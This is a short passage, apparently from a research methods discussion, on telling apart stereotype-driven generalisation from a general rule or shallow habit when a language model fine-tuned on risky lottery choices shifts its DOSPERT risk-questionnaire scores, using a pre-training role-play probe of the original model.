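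Before any training, an experimenter can give the original model a list of someone's risky lottery choices and ask it to fill in DOSPERT as that person would. The answers show which other kinds of risk-taking the model associates with taking risks with money. If these associations are stronger than the ones found in people, and the trained model's scores move by a similar amount, a stereotype in the training text is a likely explanation for the extra spread. If the trained model's scores move in quite different proportions, the experimenter should look first for a general rule or a shallow habit.
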